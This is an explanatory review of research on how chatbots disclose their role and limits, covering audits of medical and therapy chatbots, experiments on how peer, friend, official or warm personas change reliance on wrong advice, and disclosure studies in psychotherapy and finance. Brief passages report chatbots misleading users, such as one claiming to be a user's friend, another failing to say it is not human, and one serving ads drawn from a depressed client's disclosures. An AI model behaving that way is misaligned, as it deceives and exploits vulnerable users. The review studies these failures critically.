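Doctors call informal advice from a colleague a "curbside consult." *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily et al., 2026) tested whether models give that kind of advice to clinicians and different advice to everyone else. The researchers wrote 19 short cases, most of them about a mental health condition such as depression or an eating disorder. Each had three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They paired each version with each of five questions, one about what the model would recommend in general and four about medication, therapy, procedures and apps. They sent every combination three times to 41 models from eight developers and collected 35,055 responses.

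Overall, 85% of the responses recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% contained a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice. Both were more common when the person asking seemed to be a caregiver or patient than when they seemed to be a clinician. The recommendation appeared in 95% of responses to caregivers and patients and 66% of those to clinicians, and the disclaimer appeared in 14% and 6%, respectively.

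The content of the advice changed too. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When users asked only what the model would recommend, 92% of responses to clinicians included the drug, compared with 36% for caregivers and 18% for patients. Models gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions of the drug to clinicians but in only 4 of 265 to the other groups, with whom they more often discussed seeing a prescriber.

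The role a model plays here appears to depend on the user's. The models respond as a colleague to someone who writes like a doctor, and as a cautious guide who may leave out the main drug to someone who writes like a patient. That caution could well be right, but a patient reading the cautious answer has no way to know that a different one exists, and "I'm not a doctor" wouldn't tell them. A role disclosure could say, "I'm giving you a general overview, and a prescriber could discuss specific drugs with you."

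The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a condition, while the caregiver's did so in six and the patient's in seven, so some of the difference in results may come from the missing diagnosis. The models also received one message each, with no company instructions, so consumer products may show extra warnings or handle a longer conversation differently.

Whether a user sees a disclaimer depends greatly on the model. Of the 41 models, 21 included one in fewer than 2% of responses, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. A model may be acting as an adviser even if it always includes a disclaimer. When asked the general question, the models recommended an average of 11.8 treatments or resources across all the cases. A reader could reasonably give those recommendations more weight than a statement that the model is not qualified to make them.

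Disclaimers may once have been more common. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* notes that in July 2025 Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou documented declining rates of medical disclaimers across generations of models. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by generation in their newer and larger set. Among Alibaba's models, the rate in responses to patients was 8% for the oldest, 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus and 4% for the newest. The rate for Anthropic's models never exceeded 5%. The earlier decline is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model will give a disclaimer now.

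### Asking a therapy chatbot whether it is a friend

In June 2024, Sobowale and Humphrey put Petra's question directly to four popular therapy chatbots that members of the public had built on GPT-4o and published in OpenAI's GPT Store. Each researcher played two fictional clients with depression, so every chatbot had four conversations. At a suitable point the client asked, "Are you my friend?"

Three of the chatbots set a boundary every time. One reply described the chatbot as a resource for working through feelings "rather than a friend", but still offered support and guidance, which makes the reply a role disclosure. The fourth chatbot set the boundary in only one of its four conversations. It also failed twice to make clear that it wasn't human, which the other three always did.

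In 13 of 16 conversations, a therapy chatbot gave a better answer than Petra's did. Four conversations per chatbot are too few to compare the products confidently, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the test shows that a model can answer the question honestly and remain supportive. The chatbots scored well on building rapport in every conversation, including those where they declined to be a friend.

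Other statements about their roles were less reliable. All four chatbots explained their purpose, and none claimed to provide actual therapy. But two had "CBT" (cognitive behavioural therapy) in their names, although the researchers saw no sign of its methods in the conversations. A third displayed sponsored links based on what the client had said, including one to a parenting website, shown to a mother with postnatal depression. It labelled the links as sponsored, but a client seeking support might not expect what she said to determine which advertisements she saw.

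The chatbots also had trouble recognising when their role should end. When a client said that depression had made it hard to get out of bed and look after herself, they recommended professional help in 11 of the 16 conversations. After a statement about suicide, all of them recommended contacting someone, though the client often had to ask how to do so. Petra's "I feel hopeless most days" is closer to the first statement, which the chatbots handled less consistently.

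### What each audit counted as disclosure

Most of these studies measured something other than role disclosure, although each involves a model and its role.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Ting and colleagues | What a supporter did in each turn | None; this is the enacted role |
| *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* | Any acknowledgement of being an AI | Identity disclosure |
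| Flathers and colleagues | "An AI", "not a doctor" or "not qualified" | Disclaimer, mixed with identity disclosure |
| Flathers and colleagues | Advice to consult a professional | None; this is a referral |
| Sobowale and Humphrey | Whether the chatbot made clear that it wasn't human | Identity disclosure |
| Sobowale and Humphrey | The explanation of purpose and the reply to "Are you my friend?" | Role disclosure, at the start or on request |

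None of them tested whether a model discloses a change in its role without being asked. The 13 honest replies out of 16 show only how four chatbots answered a client who asked. A researcher could test unprompted disclosure by giving many models a conversation like Petra's, marking the points where the user's expectations should change, and checking whether the next reply states what the model can and can't do.

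## Experiments on how an apparent role changes reliance

Whether a chatbot should state its role depends partly on whether people act differently when its role seems different. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some keep the advice the same and change only who seems to be giving it, so any difference in what people do comes from the apparent role. Others instruct a model to play different roles and let the advice change too, as it would in a real product. By her eighth message, Petra had reason to think she was talking to a friend, and the advice had also got worse.

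### One answer in four voices

In August 2024, Wadhwa and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to reliance, with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women advise villagers on pregnancy, vaccination and child health, often with little training or supervision. They had 15 years of experience on average, and none had used a chatbot built on a large language model.

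The researchers designed four WhatsApp chatbots with different names, pictures and wording. Asked when to give the BCG vaccine, all four gave essentially the same answer: at birth or, failing that, within the first year. The neutral bot stated only this. A second added that 84% of fellow health workers in the area give the vaccine at birth. The "friend" bot attributed the answer to Radhika, a health worker nearby, and the "health department" bot cited official guidelines. In a pilot, five other health workers all recognised who was supposed to be speaking.

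Each worker first compared the bots in pairs and chose the one she preferred in each pair. Workers chose the friend bot in 53 of its 61 comparisons and chose the department bot 11 times. In a statistical model combining all the comparisons, the friend bot's odds of being chosen were 7.4 times the neutral bot's. Workers said the friend bot felt like a colleague, whom they could ask about things that would embarrass them in front of a doctor. One recalled that she stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 others for typing 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100.

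Each worker then read four mocked-up exchanges of one question and one reply, and answered yes or no when asked if she would follow the advice. Half the replies were wrong. Two exchanges covered routine matters that the workers' training clearly answered. In the other two, the official answer clashed with village life. For example, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. The correct reply tells the worker to keep counselling the family, and the wrong one tells her to stop.

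| | Routine: correct advice followed | Routine: wrong advice followed | Routine: calibrated trust (points) | Contested: correct advice followed | Contested: wrong advice followed | Contested: calibrated trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 | 85.7% | 53.3% | 32.4 |
| Peer statistics | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 | 71.4% | 80.0% | −8.6 |
| Friend's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 | 93.8% | 100.0% | −6.2 |
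| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 | 88.9% | 7.1% | 81.8 |

Calibrated trust is the percentage of correct advice that workers followed minus the percentage of wrong advice they followed. For the friend bot in routine cases, calibrated trust was minus 15 points and workers followed 90% of the wrong advice, so they must have followed 75% of the correct advice. Taken literally, these figures mean that workers were more likely to follow this bot when it was wrong than when it was right.

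That would be reading too much into small numbers. Judging by the percentages, workers followed the friend bot's correct advice 9 times out of 12 and its wrong advice 18 times out of 20. If they had followed the correct advice two more times, the difference would have been slightly positive. The friend bot's calibrated trust also did not differ significantly from the neutral bot's (p = 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Two other results were significant. Workers followed more wrong advice from the friend bot than from the neutral one (p = 0.025), and they were better at telling the department bot's correct advice from its wrong advice (p = 0.040). The second result also rests on few answers, since workers judged the department bot's wrong advice only 11 times in routine cases and followed it once.

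In interviews, one worker said that the friend bot had confirmed something she did every day, so she gave it "a quick yes". Another caught an error by the department bot because its official style made her slow down and compare the reply with what she knew.

Formality may not be the whole explanation, though. The workers had learned official practice in their training, so they could check a false statement about the guidelines from memory, but they had no way to check what Radhika had said. Someone without that training couldn't check an official-sounding statement and might obey it. It would therefore be risky to conclude that a chatbot for patients, or for Petra, should sound like a government department.

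The four bots' content also differed slightly. "Radhika did this" makes a claim that "do this" doesn't, and if true, that claim would be some evidence of what works locally. This is one reason to share Wadhwa and colleagues' caution about calling the workers irrational. They use "overreliance" for the behaviour and "situated trust" for the reasoning behind it. Colleagues often know better than distant officials what a family will accept and which referrals will go through, so trusting them usually serves a health worker well. It stops doing so when a chatbot imitates a colleague and nobody is answerable for the advice as a colleague would be.

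An identity disclosure would not have corrected the false belief, because all four bots were openly bots and the belief was about where the advice came from. Saying "No colleague of yours has said this" would have corrected it, but would also have removed most of the bot's appeal.

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a chatbot that uses the peer voice while a worker is exploring a topic, then switches to an official voice and cites the guideline when she is about to decide on a dose or a referral. This would be deliberate role drift, and the official voice would be as false as Radhika's unless the health department endorsed the advice.

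The experiment was limited to women from one Indian state, who judged still images of single exchanges, and no patient's care depended on their answers. Over months of real use, the friend's stories could become more persuasive or start to seem scripted. Each worker also saw two of the bots in routine cases and the other two in contested ones, so the two halves of the table compare different people. Even so, the experiment is rare evidence that changing the apparent speaker changes which wrong advice people say they will act on.

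### A warm tone and the decision to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a chatbot's friendly tone affects reliance without the chatbot claiming an identity. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. One group saw plain answers, and the other saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could look up anything, and with their consent a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

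When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer (log-odds coefficient 0.72, p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but the estimate was nearly as large when the chatbot was right (0.66) and just missed significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth makes people agree more in general. People would then accept both right and wrong answers more often, and the difference between these two rates, which make up calibrated trust, might hardly change.

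Warmth had no clear effect on how many questions people got right. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still answer incorrectly, because two of the three remaining options were also wrong.

Warmth also did not clearly change whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking looked like a habit, since 82 people opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check. The study therefore does not support the idea that a warm chatbot makes careful users careless. It suggests that many users never check, and that a warm tone may move them slightly further towards what the chatbot says.

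The difference in tone was modest, since people rated even the plain chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7. The questions were also trivia, whereas Petra's question about her job mattered far more to her, and she had no web page to check the answer against.

### Labels, visible "thinking" and what ratings can show

Most other experiments on apparent roles collect only ratings. Khadpe and colleagues found in 2020 that describing the same system with metaphors that suggested different levels of competence changed how people evaluated it and whether they were willing to adopt it. In 2023 Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who expected it to care rated it as more trustworthy and empathetic. Chatbots have changed so much since then that these results are mostly of historical interest, but they established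 that the beliefs people bring to a conversation can affect how they view it.

The "thinking" that many chatbots display before they reply is a newer way to plant such beliefs. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and about a situation that had upset them. For five seconds before the advice arrived, one group read that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and validating. Another read that it aimed to give expert guidance based on evidence, and a third saw no thinking. The chatbot generated everyone's advice from the same instructions.

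People who saw the caring statement rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 49 out of 100, compared with 39 among those who saw the expert statement and 35 among those who saw no thinking. The caring-statement group also found the chatbot warmer than the no-thinking group did. The expert statement raised "understanding and trust" from 62 with no thinking to 72, but three of the four items on that scale are about whether the chatbot understood the user, and only one is about trust. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly between the groups, even though one had read a statement claiming expertise.

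The statement comes close to a role disclosure, since it tells users in what capacity the chatbot is about to speak. It was also misleading, because the promise had no effect on how the software produced the advice. Some participants noticed the mismatch, including one who had expected a strategic, personalised answer and was disappointed to get a basic one. Others found the caring version patronising. Cox and colleagues asked people whether the reply had made them more willing to follow the suggestion, but did not measure whether anyone followed it.

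Advice's source label and style normally go together, but Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied them separately in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. They wrote advice for eight money problems in three styles: the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, the structured style of a financial planner, and the chatty style of an online forum. The figures, reasoning and recommendation stayed the same. Some of the 285 American participants saw a correct source label, some saw no label, and some saw a false one.

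Advice in the planner's style scored higher than advice in the AI's style on nine of ten ratings, including intended reliance, where the difference was 0.23 standard deviations. Most of this advantage was present without any label. Correct labels significantly changed only one rating, how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation. False labels had more effect. Labeling AI-style advice as a planner's or a forum's raised its ratings for fit and overall quality by 0.42 standard deviations each. Neither correct nor false labels clearly affected intended reliance.

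These results suggest that a label alone may not settle what people take a chatbot to be. A model that writes like a financial planner gains some of a planner's credibility without claiming to be one, so its writing style can work against a role disclosure. Kapadia and colleagues also found signs that people compare advice more critically when it carries an AI label, but they present this as a description of their data, not a tested effect. None of the advice was deliberately wrong, so the experiment provides no evidence about overreliance.

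Claiming a close relationship can also backfire. In *CompanionSim* (2026), chatbots that made claims about their relationship with the user got lower ratings for likability and trust. The friend bot in Rajasthan relied mainly on stories about colleagues, which may be why it met no such resistance. On this evidence, "Of course I am. I'm always here for you" might have put some users off, although Petra, unlike the raters, had asked for that reassurance.

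A finding that some role makes a chatbot seem more trustworthy is weak evidence that people will do what it says. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide about a donation, with real incentives, after talking to an AI, to another person or to nobody. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also more sycophantic, but their donations did not differ. In Rajasthan, the workers' preferences were also a poor guide to reliance, because the bot they liked least was the one whose errors they caught most often.

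Even ratings are scarce for the three roles that matter most to Petra. *Frictionless Love* (2026) points out that research on AI companions rarely separates one type from another, such as a romantic partner from a therapist. The student survey in *When AI Gives Advice* compared a coach with a friend, but only on expectations and preferences. No published trial seems to have put the labels "therapist", "coach" and "friend" on the same replies and counted how much wrong advice people followed under each. The nearest substitute is the Indian friend bot, although it was more of a colleague than a friend.

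### A persona with a past

In *Collective Voice*, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot pose as a mentor who had recovered from an eating disorder and introduce its suggestions with first-person stories about that recovery. A second chatbot posed as a lay mentor with no such history. Twenty-six women with eating disorders used each chatbot for ten days.

The design falls between the two kinds of experiment, because the persona added stories but was meant to leave the support itself unchanged. The researchers checked this by having both chatbots reply to 73 posts from an online forum. One chatbot offered emotional support and information about as often as the other. The recovered peer told a story of its "own" in 68 of its replies, and the lay mentor did so in one at most.

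Eighteen women felt a stronger bond with the recovered peer, and 2 with the lay mentor. For emotional support, 16 favored the peer and 8 the lay mentor. For informational support, 11 favored the lay mentor and 6 the peer. Seven women trusted the peer more, 5 trusted the lay mentor more, and 14 saw no difference. Slightly more women preferred the lay mentor overall (13 against 9), although many of them said it depended on what they needed at the time.

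Choi and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing emotional trust, the sense that someone understands you, from epistemic trust, the willingness to believe what they tell you. The stories readily produced emotional trust, while epistemic trust depended more on whether the guidance was specific and usable. For some women, though, feeling close to the persona also made them more willing to believe it. The persona also discouraged one woman, who said that hearing from someone who had already recovered made her own recovery feel further away.

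The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the peer chatbot's experiences were simulated, but many women still found something authentic in them. Some thought the experiences came from real people, including one who supposed that the makers had built the chatbot from data collected from people who had recovered. In fact, GPT-4 generated the stories, following instructions to play a peer.

This result doesn't really conflict with the one from Rajasthan, where a peer's voice made people accept more wrong advice. Choi and colleagues asked about trust and did not test whether participants would catch planted errors. A woman who reports equal trust in both chatbots might still follow the peer's bad suggestion more readily, and the health workers might have reported equal trust in all four bots if asked.

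### When the role changes the advice

Outside experiments, a company that gives its chatbot a new role usually changes the chatbot's advice too. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the advice changes in *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen*. They gave three fairly small models 5,000 questions that people caring for relatives with dementia had posted on two online forums. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, which was trained on medical text.

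Each model answered every question in four roles: Inform (explaining the evidence), Coach (judging how urgent the situation is and giving concrete next steps), Relate (validating and reassuring), and Listen (reflecting what the person has said without directing them). Each model also answered every question in two comparison conditions, one with no assigned role and one in which it only summarised material retrieved from a database on dementia. With three models and 5,000 questions, the six conditions produced about 90,000 answers.

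Another model, GPT-5-nano, then went through a checklist for each answer. The checklist, which clinicians helped to develop, covers five kinds of risk: inattention, bias and stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical affirmation, and "epistemic arrogance", which is roughly unjustified certainty. Each kind has several yes-or-no questions. The score is the average, over the five kinds, of the share of questions that raised a flag:

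risk score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

Suppose an answer raises a quarter of the flags for inattention, half of those for arrogance and none of the others. Its score is (0.25 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.15. The score counts problems without weighting them by severity, so a missed hint of danger can count the same as slight overconfidence.

Separately, 125 people rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the risk scores for questions that sought both information and emotional support, next to the ratings combined across all questions and models.

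| Role | Risk: GPT-4o-mini | Risk: Llama | Risk: MedGemma | Rated helpful | Rated safe and trustworthy | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 0.051 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 3.68 | 3.89 | 3.68 |
| Summary only | 0.076 | 0.219 | 0.189 | 3.76 | 4.07 | 3.78 |
| Inform | 0.069 | 0.148 | 0.095 | 3.76 | 4.11 | 3.79 |
| Coach | 0.110 | 0.150 | 0.244 | 3.94 | 4.03 | 3.81 |
| Relate | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.133 | 3.08 | 4.02 | 3.59 |
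| Listen | 0.097 | 0.083 | 0.274 | 2.66 | 3.45 | 3.10 |

The same role could be risky in one model and comparatively safe in another. The listen role gave MedGemma its highest risk score and Llama its lowest. Assigning any role lowered Llama's risk, while coaching roughly doubled GPT-4o-mini's. The models had retrieved material in all four roles but apparently not when no role was assigned, which may explain part of the difference from the "none assigned" row. This doesn't affect comparisons among the four roles.

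Goel and colleagues conclude that people rate directive and informative roles as more helpful and trustworthy even though those roles carry more risk. This fits Coach, which had the highest overall rating and raised risk in two of the three models. It fits Inform badly, because Inform was rated almost as highly as Coach but its risk was well below Coach's in two models and about the same in the third. Listen had the opposite pattern, with high risk in two models and the lowest ratings. A safer conclusion would be that coaching can sound better than it is.

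This could happen because readers can see at once that a coach's answer tells them what to do next and doesn't hedge much, but most lack the knowledge to see that it is too certain or has missed a sign of danger. The raters were members of the public, not caregivers, so they had little to check the answers against. Two of the seven qualities they rated were usefulness of information and actionability, and Listen was bound to score badly on those because it was instructed to hold back advice.

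Listen's low ratings may also be partly due to a lack of disclosure. Reflective listening is standard practice in counselling, where the client usually knows why the counsellor isn't offering solutions. The raters saw a single reply that offered no solution and didn't explain why. Goel and colleagues ask how a system could make its stance clear without seeming evasive. A sentence such as "I'll just listen for now, and we can look at options whenever you like" might do this, but they did not test one.

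Nobody in this study relied on the advice, so it shows only how a role changes the advice and how people judge it. The experiment in Rajasthan shows how an apparent role changes whether people would act on advice. In a product, the two effects would multiply. To use invented figures, if a chatbot with no particular role gives wrong advice 5% of the time and people follow 55% of that wrong advice, then 2.75% of its answers are both wrong and followed. If it shifts into a role in which 10% of its advice is wrong and people follow 90% of that, the figure is 9%, more than three times as high. A company that had tested its model only in the default role would miss this increase.

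## Experiments on telling people the role or its limits

An experimenter can also keep the voice and advice the same and add only a statement of the speaker's role, so that any difference in people's behavior comes from the statement. Few of these experiments involve chatbots. Psychotherapists and financial regulators have tested such statements on clients for much longer, and their results give some idea of what a chatbot's statement could achieve.

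### Preparing people for therapy

Someone who has never seen a therapist may expect instructions, as from a doctor, and give up when the therapist mostly asks questions. Role induction, an early explanation of what therapist and client will each do, is meant to prevent this. The idea dates to at least a 1968 paper by Orne and Wender. Johns Hopkins Guides' *Role Induction*, a clinical reference, quotes them as saying that people learn from their culture what to expect of others in familiar situations. Therapy is unfamiliar to most people who start it, and many leave early. A 1993 review cited in *Premature discontinuation in adult psychotherapy* (2012) put the average dropout rate at 47%.

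*Interventions to Increase Attendance at Psychotherapy* (Oldham, Kellett and Miles, 2012) pooled randomised trials that counted attendance from records instead of asking patients. Fourteen tests, with 831 patients, compared people the clinic had prepared for therapy with people it hadn't. Preparation raised attendance by 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.72), which is a large effect for an explanation. If half of all patients attended, that would correspond to attendance rates of about 62% in the prepared group and 38% among the others.

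The estimated effect of preparation is probably too large. Eleven of the fourteen tests favoured preparation, and three went very slightly the other way. The biggest effect, 1.53, came from a trial of 30 people in which immigrants listened to a recorded explanation. Small trials with disappointing results also seem to be missing from the literature. When Oldham and colleagues corrected for this across all the ways of raising attendance that they studied, the average effect fell from 0.38 to 0.26.

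"Preparation" also covers much more than stating a role. Some patients practised group exercises, some learned how many sessions people usually need before they improve, and some had four half-hour support sessions. A chatbot that adds two sentences to a reply gives far less preparation. All three unsuccessful trials used videos, but so did several of the successful ones, so these results don't show that people need a conversation instead.

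Attendance is also harder to interpret for a companion app than for a clinic. Patients who leave therapy early tend to do worse, so more sessions are usually a good sign, but an app that increased use might simply be fostering dependence. Evidence on recovery is more useful. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Role Induction in Psychotherapy* (Swift, Penix and Li, 2023) found that role induction reduced dropout and modestly improved patients' condition at the end of treatment. So an early explanation can change what people do and perhaps how they fare, at least when it is backed by a professional.

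Oldham and colleagues also found that letting patients choose their therapist or appointment time had the largest effect of all (0.64, from three small tests). Sending patients a questionnaire before their first assessment seems to have discouraged some of them (−0.26, from one trial of 240 people). A chatbot that asks Petra whether she wants advice or a listener gives her a choice, but she might close the window if it gave her a form to fill in instead.

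### A form that states a financial firm's role

American investors have long had trouble telling broker-dealers from investment advisers. A broker-dealer carries out trades, usually for a commission on each. An investment adviser is a fiduciary, with a legal duty of care and loyalty to the client, and typically charges a percentage of the client's assets. Many firms offer both services.

*Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers* (Hung, Clancy and colleagues, 2008) is a study of the confusion by the research organisation RAND for the federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It drew on a survey of 654 people and six focus groups. Many participants didn't understand how investment advisers and broker-dealers differed in duties, services or fees. They partly blamed advertisements that promised "We do it all" and generic titles such as "financial advisor". "Assistant" is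 at least as vague a title. Most participants were nevertheless happy with their own financial professional, often after years together, so clients' satisfaction isn't evidence that a role is clear. Petra might well have been satisfied with her chatbot too.

The SEC's remedy was Form CRS, a short relationship summary that firms have had to give ordinary investors since mid-2020. It describes the services, fees, obligations and conflicts of interest for each kind of account, so in principle it discloses the firm's role.

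In 2018, RAND tested a draft of the SEC's disclosure form for brokers and advisers. Nearly 90% of the 1,816 people it surveyed said the form would help them decide, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC tests show investors don't understand disclosure form for brokers, advisers*. In the same survey, 77.8% rated the section on types of service as easy to understand or "just right". The results were much worse in RAND's in-depth interviews, which the Consumer Federation of America (2018) quoted at length in a letter to the SEC. One reader seemed to follow the section on fees but later answered that advisers had more incentive than brokers to encourage frequent trading, when in fact brokers have more. Others couldn't reconcile the firm's promise to act in their interest with its admission that its interests might conflict with theirs.

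The federation wanted the SEC to impose a fiduciary duty on brokers instead of relying on disclosure, so it had a motive to emphasize the failures. It had also helped to commission a separate test, announced in *Independent Testing Shows SEC's Proposed Customer Relationship Summary Form May Add to Investor Confusion* (2018). But that motive does not easily explain the gap between what people said about the form and what they could do with it. A chatbot study that only asks users whether a notice was helpful could miss the same kind of gap.

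In a later experiment, *Disclosure of Investment Advisor and Broker-Dealer Relationships*, Wan and Lighthall (2022) measured comprehension and choice as well as opinion. They had 618 people answer questions about the two services and choose one for an imaginary investment, both before and after reading a disclosure form. People rated the form 81 out of 100 for helpfulness, and their scores rose on most questions. The share who chose an adviser fell from 77.7% to 61.5%.

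Everyone read a form, so there was no group to show what answering the same questions twice would have done on its own. But Wan and Lighthall did assign people at random to the SEC's draft or to a version with about 45% fewer words. Their counts show how much that mattered:

| | Longer form (308 people) | Shorter form (310 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from adviser to broker | 100 (32%) | 33 (11%) |
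| Switched from broker to adviser | 11 (4%) | 22 (7%) |
| Kept their first choice | 197 (64%) | 255 (82%) |

Wan and Lighthall think the move towards brokers was informed, because it was greater among people with more investment experience and among those who had learned more. The table makes this less convincing, since both versions improved comprehension about equally but nearly all of the net movement came from the longer one. The longer version may have contained relevant details that the questions missed, or its wording may have influenced the choice. Nobody can say whether the people who switched were right, because the better option depends on how often someone trades and how much help they want. The experiment does establish that two accurate statements of the same role can lead people to different decisions.

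Some of the forms that firms later wrote were less careful than the ones in the experiment. When SEC staff reviewed firms' forms in 2021, they found small print, marketing language and terms such as "riskless principal", according to BenefitsPRO (2021). If a legislature required chatbots to state their role, companies would probably write disclosures with similar problems, including marketing phrases such as "I'm here to support your journey".

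### When disclosure makes the advice worse

Form CRS also tells clients that the firm may profit from its recommendations. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how such a disclosure affects both the adviser and the person being advised.

In one experiment, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close sent them suggestions. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high. The estimators knew about this conflict of interest in one condition but not in another.

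The advisers' suggestions averaged about $4 higher when the conflict of interest was disclosed than when it was hidden. Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, which would have helped them if the advice had stayed the same. But they marked the suggestions down by less than an extra $3, so their final guesses were further off.

Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Estimators could not tell how large a discount was enough.

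Later experiments looked at when disclosure does help. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to take the advice, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was biased. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers turn down the conflict. Many who knew they would have to disclose it turned it down to protect their reputations, and their clients got better advice.

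The people who design a language model might feel licensed by its disclaimer, though the model itself presumably doesn't. A product team that has put "not a therapist" at the top of the screen may feel easier about making the chatbot warmer and letting it counsel people for longer. This is a guess, since these experiments involved individual advisers, not companies. If it is right, an experiment that adds a disclaimer to an otherwise identical chatbot will miss the harm, because it keeps fixed the behaviour that the team would have changed.

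The research on pressure is more encouraging. Petra can decide alone, close the chat and change her mind. She could also hear about the chatbot's limits from an app store or a regulator rather than from the chatbot itself.

### Disclaimers on chatbots

*Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger et al., 2024) reports an online experiment with 594 people. The experiment varied whether people first got a warning that a mock-up chatbot might be inaccurate, and whether the chatbot wrote in an authoritative style. The warning had no clear effect on trust, but the authoritative style raised it. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more persuaded by it. Chatbots and their users have changed since, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but it fits the more recent finding that a financial planner's writing style raised ratings of unlabelled advice.

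Todkar (2026) varied the position of a disclaimer in a small exploratory study, *The Transparency Trap*. Fifty-two people gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI. Each paragraph had a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in ordinary or bold type, or no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

That is weak evidence that placement doesn't matter. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one, so they can't have been reporting its influence very accurately. The study also doesn't show that disclaimers create overconfidence, despite its subtitle. Its most useful result is one participant's comment that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence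 in it.

Neither experiment included the sentence "I'm not a therapist", measured how much wrong advice people followed, or tested whether trust carries over from one role to another.

### Reminders that a companion isn't human

Several American states now require companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't human, in some states every three hours. In early 2026, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders might do harm. Michigan State University (2026) describes their article as a commentary, so they based their argument on earlier research and did not test reminders themselves.

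The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that reminders tell people in relationships with chatbots nothing new, because they already know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. People confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge or tease them, and they feel closer to anyone they confide in. A reminder that they're talking to a machine could therefore prompt them to confide more and strengthen the attachment.

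Each step of this argument is plausible, but the conclusion holds only if the reminder affects users strongly while telling them what they already know. If users already know that the companion is an AI and stopped noticing the reminder weeks ago, it is hard to see how it could make them confide more. The argument is stronger for someone who had become absorbed in the conversation and is jolted by the reminder.

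A person who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness may feel worse when reminded that nobody is there, according to the two researchers in the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. They think the danger is smaller in less emotional conversations. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide, and whose last message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The case shows that knowing a companion isn't human doesn't necessarily keep someone safe, though one case can't show that a reminder would have made things worse.

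Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out which wording and timing of reminders work, and for whom. They don't want to abolish reminders. Their case is also specific to identity disclosure. The argument about confiding gives no reason to think that telling people what the chatbot can and can't do would backfire.

### Why people can read a limit and carry on

People often don't take in the statement. Wan and Lighthall describe an experiment by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch in which people spent about a minute on a privacy disclosure that should have taken around 30 minutes to read, and 98% of them agreed to hand over their first-born child. Habituation makes this worse. Someone who has dismissed the same notice 50 times without consequence has learned to ignore it, and is likely to do so even when it matters. People are especially likely to ignore reminders shown at fixed intervals,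 because these are unrelated to what they have just written.

People who do read the statement may take it as a recommendation. Some of RAND's interviewees saw the list of conflicts as a sign that the firm was being "transparent or honest", much as Todkar's participant did with the AI disclaimer. That is reasonable, since a speaker who admits a weakness is, other things being equal, more honest than one who hides it. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a particular answer is right because the speaker is honest about its limits. A general warning such as "may be inaccurate" makes this mistake easy, because it doesn't show which answer to doubt. The mistake would be harder to make after reading "I don't know your notice period, so check your contract before you act on this."

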